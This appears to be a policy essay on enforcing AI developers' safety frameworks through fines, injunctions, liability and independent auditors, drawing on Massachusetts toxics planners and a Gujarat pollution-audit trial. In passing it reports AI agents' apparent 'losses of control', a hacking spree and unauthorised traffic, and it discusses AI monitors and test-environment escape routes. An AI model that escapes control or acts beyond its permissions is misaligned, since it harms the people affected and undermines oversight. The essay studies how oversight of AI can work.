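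Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same nine months, although much of the loss came from changes in the value of its convertible notes and derivatives rather than from running the business.

The total also depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control broke a developer's framework, the maximum under SB 53 would be $80 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum for 80 violations would be $400,000 across two defendants. But a court could instead count each customer who received a misleading assurance as a violation. With a million customers, the maximum would then be $2.5 billion for each defendant, which would make the smallest penalty in the table the largest.

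For a company that cares only about money, a fine works if

*chance of paying the fine × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule*

Suppose a developer earns an extra $50 million by skipping a safeguard it promised in its plan and releasing a model a week early. If the state has a one in five chance of proving a breach, the fine has to exceed $250 million to make this unprofitable on average. If the promise is so vague that the chance is one in 50, the fine has to exceed $2.5 billion. Legislators could raise the maximum fine, but it would probably be easier to improve the chance of proving a breach by requiring clearer promises and better records.

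### What can cost more than a fine

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could cost a developer far more than a fine under SB 53. If a judge delayed a model that would earn $50 million a week by four weeks, the developer would lose $200 million. An injunction also replaces the developer's wording with the court's, which makes the next breach easier to prove.

A settlement can do the same. In October 2026, a children's health network and its technology contractor settled claims by New York and Connecticut that they had failed to protect patients' data. According to Crowell & Moring, they agreed to pay about $2.7 million and adopt specific security measures, and they will owe another $1.3 million if either breaks the agreement. A state could settle with an AI developer on similar terms, covering test environments and monitoring instead of patient records.

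Somebody still has to decide what counts as secure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A judge in the OpenAI case might have to decide whether these measures are adequate, with less expertise than a specialist regulator. An order against one developer would also leave its rivals free to carry on as before, so OpenAI has some grounds to complain that the state has singled it out.

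Disclosure can hurt a company as well. A lawsuit can reveal internal messages that no published framework would contain, and customers and investors may react to them. A 1% fall in the value of a $500 billion company costs its owners $5 billion, or 5,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. If a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue over materially misleading statements in its registration statement. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 17 November, so its lawyers have a strong reason to check what the document says about safety.

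But disclosure can also expose honest developers to punishment. The most striking figure in California's complaint, the 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI itself. Managers at other companies may conclude that they would be better off not counting such incidents. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting developers from fines over incidents they report promptly, while keeping heavy penalties for hiding them.

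Liability has the advantage that damages grow with the harm. Athrappully reports that California also bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, so OpenAI could not escape a claim for damages just by showing that no employee ordered an attack. But if a company could not pay for a catastrophe, insurance might not cover the rest. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic has told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

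If a developer wrote in its safety framework that a certain test was necessary and then skipped it, victims suing for damages could use the framework to show that the developer knew about the danger and knew what to do about it. A developer that wrote only that it would test "as appropriate" would be harder to sue or fine.

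## Who checks the plan: certified planners, auditors and state reviewers

Massachusetts requires companies to have a certified planner sign each plan for reducing toxic chemicals. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own staff approve reactors' security plans. These reviewers differ in who chooses and pays them, and a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters a great deal. Auditors there often reported false pollution readings when factories hired them, but the same audit firms were much more honest at factories that could not choose them.

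### A planner's signature

Massachusetts requires a certified planner to approve a company's toxics plan, but the company doesn't have to send the plan to the state, according to MassDEP, the state's environmental department. The plan stays at the plant, where officials can ask to see it. The state receives a summary with figures for chemical use and waste, adjusted for changes in output (TURI, *Developing TUR Plans*). The planner may therefore be the only person outside the company's management who reads the whole plan.

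Planners need seven years of relevant full-time work, although a degree can replace up to five of them. To certify plans for any company, they must also take a course and pass a state exam. TURI's *2026 Toxics Use Reduction Planner Course* consists of six weeks of online study and four days of classes. Planners renew their certification every two years. They need 30 credits of continuing education before the first renewal and 24 before each later one, according to TURI's *Requirements to be a certified Toxics Use Reduction Planner* (2025).

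Some planners may certify plans only for their own employer. They need at least a year of toxics work at the plant whose plan they certify, and they can qualify through work experience instead of the exam.

The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Certification of Toxics Use Reduction and Resource Conservation Plans* allows a planner to sign a plan only if, in his or her "independent professional judgment", it meets the state's rules and shows a reasonable, good-faith effort to find and evaluate ways to use less of the toxic chemicals. The planner must try to obtain the information needed to judge this and keep records of the review for five years. A senior manager signs separately to confirm that the plan is accurate.

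So the planner certifies the effort that went into the plan, not its results. A company could reject every option it studied, for good reasons, and its plan would still qualify for certification. This fits the law, which never required companies to adopt anything.

Planners are less independent than the regulation's wording suggests. An in-house planner certifies their own employer's plan. TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Planners* describes outside planners as authorised to prepare and certify plans, so the same person can write a plan and certify it. This may do little harm when planning saves money, because a company that expects savings wants a planner who will find them. It would be a bigger problem for an AI developer's plan, because an honest planner might conclude that the developer should delay a profitable model.

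Nobody seems to have measured how much the planners add. TURI says in *Toxics Use Reduction Planning* that it has trained and certified more than 1,000 people, and that companies have cut their toxic waste by over 66% since 1989. That figure doesn't separate the planners' work from everything else that changed in 37 years. Bennear's comparison of states with and without planning mandates can't separate it either. In *Low Hanging Fruit*, Campbell and Levenstein drew on interviews with planners to argue that toxics planning had brought about only limited change. TURI warns in its training slides about plans that leave out options and analysis. If planners certified those plans, their certification doesn't guarantee even that a plan is complete.

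### What auditors reported in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

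But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use, so it barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that appeared to need these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and made four changes there:

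- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

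Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not know that anyone might check. The table compares the two systems. Its figures for the new system are approximate because they come from adding up the study's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
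| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors had tended to report readings just below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of auditors' dust readings in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

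In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were less likely to report compliance at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So even if better auditors volunteered for the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

It is harder to say which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors could have kept the higher fee without reporting more accurately if there had been no repeat visits, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in customers if plants had chosen their own auditors.

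### Honest audits and cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Plants in the new system had reduced it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by 0.30 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste uses up in a river, a drop of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191.

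These results are less certain than those on reporting. The water estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in air pollution, even though false reports about air had fallen the most. A few very dirty plants in the old system also raise the average effect. When they capped the top 1% of readings, the overall effect fell by almost half, though they think the high readings were genuine.

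The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or disconnected the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits changed what a plant did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

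Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither the company nor an official can. The state also requires someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the repeat visits could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

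The same conflict of interest exists outside India. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires the auditor. They cite two studies of credit rating agencies, which many bond issuers pay to rate their own debt. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged certain securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

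The closest evidence from accident prevention comes from Responsible Care, whose members hired their own outside auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that these audits had no significant effect on accidents. That could be because members chose their own auditors, but an independent auditor using the same management-system checklist might have done no better.

### Illinois and California

Starting in January 2028, annual audits in Illinois will check whether developers have complied with their own safety frameworks. The full report goes to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, according to National Law Review. The ban on financial interests between auditor and developer should stop the auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the developer hires the auditor, which will want to be hired again the next year.

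Sending the full report to the state is an advantage. California officials could not demand a developer's unredacted framework, but Illinois officials would at least have an outsider's account of it. However, the regulator under Gujarat's old system also received every report, and the reports were still unreliable.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to get an audit, as a law firm notes in a summary on the legal site Mondaq. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, whose headline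 is misleading on this point.

Starting in 2029, Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state before they check compliance with California law. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or personal interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not assess its own earlier work. It also may not use anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. These rules are stricter than those for Massachusetts planners. They remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still have the usual one because the developer pays them.

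Each audit report must cover whether the developer followed its internal safety standards, what it should fix and how the audit was limited. The last requirement could be quite useful, because if a developer refused to show an auditor its records, the report would have to include that the audit was limited.

The other law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher status as "independent verification organisations" if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. They will report every year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit under the law as relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to get audited voluntarily, but also to look for a lenient auditor, because a favourable report would help them most in court.

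SB 813 also requires the state to accept earlier audits where the requirements are similar enough. Mondaq gives ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as an example. Accepting earlier audits saves money, but experience with Responsible Care suggests caution about audits that mainly confirm that a management system exists.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September, speeds up implementation of both laws. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asks for advice on requiring developers to have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified.

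Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that one idea under consideration was to have independent third parties write the developers' safety plans. An outsider might write a more demanding plan than the developer would. But the plan would leave out much of what the developer knows about its own systems, and the state would need somebody else to check it.

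### Letting the state choose

According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, acknowledged at a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Gujarat's auditors had the same reason to please their clients, though there is no suggestion that METR has falsified anything.

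The advisers want California to license verification organisations and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or expertise. They also want the state to consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers would no longer pick who tests them. This would be the closest any American AI law has come to the Gujarat system.

In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of favourable reactions, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI finds it encouraging that the advisers' report leaves the legislature to decide who pays and selects the verifiers. Given the Gujarat evidence, though, these may be the most important decisions. The advisers also propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing programme. That suggests they expect companies to keep paying auditors, although the money could go through the state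 first.

If an official assigns auditors, a developer could lobby for a sympathetic one, and a hostile official could pick a harsh one. Random assignment, by lottery among qualified auditors, would avoid both problems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as one surely would with a frontier AI developer.

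### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees little of what happens between visits. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). California may require this. In his order, Newsom asked about making developers host a verification organisation on site, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says the advisers' report calls for mandatory embedded evaluators.

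The case for embedding evaluators is fairly strong. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have asked its engineers about the unauthorised traffic of May 2026 well before the company's audit in July. Embedding also makes it harder for a company to prepare for an inspection. Even under Gujarat's reformed audit system, only the repeat visits were a surprise. Plants knew the dates of the audits themselves in advance, so they could run their pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards.

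Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff may come to see things the developer's way. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The trial by Duflo and colleagues is more hopeful, since audit firms reported more honestly once their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about a day at the plant on each visit. An embedded evaluator would spend months with the same people, so rotating evaluators and having someone else recheck a sample of their findings makes sense.

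Under a voluntary promise, the company could also choose a friendly evaluator, restrict what the evaluator sees or end the arrangement after a critical report. The table compares each arrangement with the Gujarat trial on three of the trial's four features. None appears to have the fourth, pay linked to accuracy.

| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
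| **Gujarat trial** | Random assignment | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| **Massachusetts planners** | The company | The company | Officials can read the plan at the plant |
| **Illinois audits** | The developer | The developer | Officials receive the full report |
| **SB 813 and AB 1405** | The company | The company | The state can investigate auditors |
| **November 2026 proposals** | Possibly the state | Undecided | The state could revoke a licence |
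| **Voluntary embedded evaluators** | Up to the company | Up to the company | Nobody has to |

### Too few auditors, too little access

Random assignment works best with many auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. The pool for frontier AI is likely to be much smaller, since many of the people who understand these models work for the developers. AB 1405's 12-month rule is sensible, but it will shrink the pool further by keeping some of these people from auditing a former employer.

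Suppose only four organisations can test a frontier model properly, and each tests two of the eight developers every year. With random assignment, an organisation would return to the same developer about once every four years, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that developer. A state would hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so would remove a quarter of the country's testing capacity. In Gujarat, losing one of the 34 firms would have removed only about 3% of capacity.

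One advantage of a small market is that an organisation with a few famous clients has a reputation that a false report about any of them could ruin. But Duflo and colleagues note that recent American history suggests reporting doesn't stay reliable without a regulator watching, even in very concentrated markets. Training more auditors would help, and Massachusetts shows that a state can run a course and an exam for decades. A requirement of seven years' relevant experience would be hard to meet in AI, though, because few people have spent that long testing large models.

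Auditors also need access. An auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from the chimney, but an AI evaluator can test only the model and records that the developer provides. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* reports that METR said it had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model during its evaluation, which made the results hard to interpret. Soft pressure could work partly through access, since an evaluator that complains too much may get even less of it next time. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure because the evaluator would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

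### Was the plan followed, and is it any good?

The repeat visits in Gujarat worked because two people measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, and because the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre to compare those readings with. AI auditors have no such agreed limit. Two competent evaluators could disagree in good faith about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a bonus for accuracy might only reward agreement with the second evaluator.

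Illinois avoids this difficulty by making the developer's own framework the standard. The auditor can check whether staff ran the tests the developer promised in it, or whether two people approved each request for access to the model weights. These checks are useful, and another auditor could repeat them. But a developer with a weak framework can pass every year. Annual audits also make a breach of the framework more likely to be discovered, which gives the developer more reason to promise less.

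Judging whether a plan is good enough is a different job, and independence alone doesn't equip an auditor to do it, as federal meat inspectors' trouble with HACCP plans showed. An early version of California's auditor legislation reflected this difference. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have had a state commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and separate "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond them. The enacted laws took a different form.

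The November proposals address the problem again by combining state standards with independent verification. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, particularly welcomed this combination. Under these proposals, an auditor could fail a developer for having a bad plan as well as for not following its plan.

Before it has such standards, a state could borrow from Massachusetts and have the auditor confirm that the developer made a serious effort to find safer options and explained why it rejected any of them. An expert can judge this without knowing the exact chance of a catastrophe. Legislators would first have to require developers to list those options.

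Regulators could also test auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, a regulator could arrange with a few trusted people at a developer to plant a harmless fault, such as a gap in an access log or an unapproved route out of a test environment. If the auditor missed it, the regulator would learn of a weakness that a certificate could not reveal. The test would provide less evidence of how well the auditor handles new dangers, because it can only use the kinds of problems that someone has already thought of.
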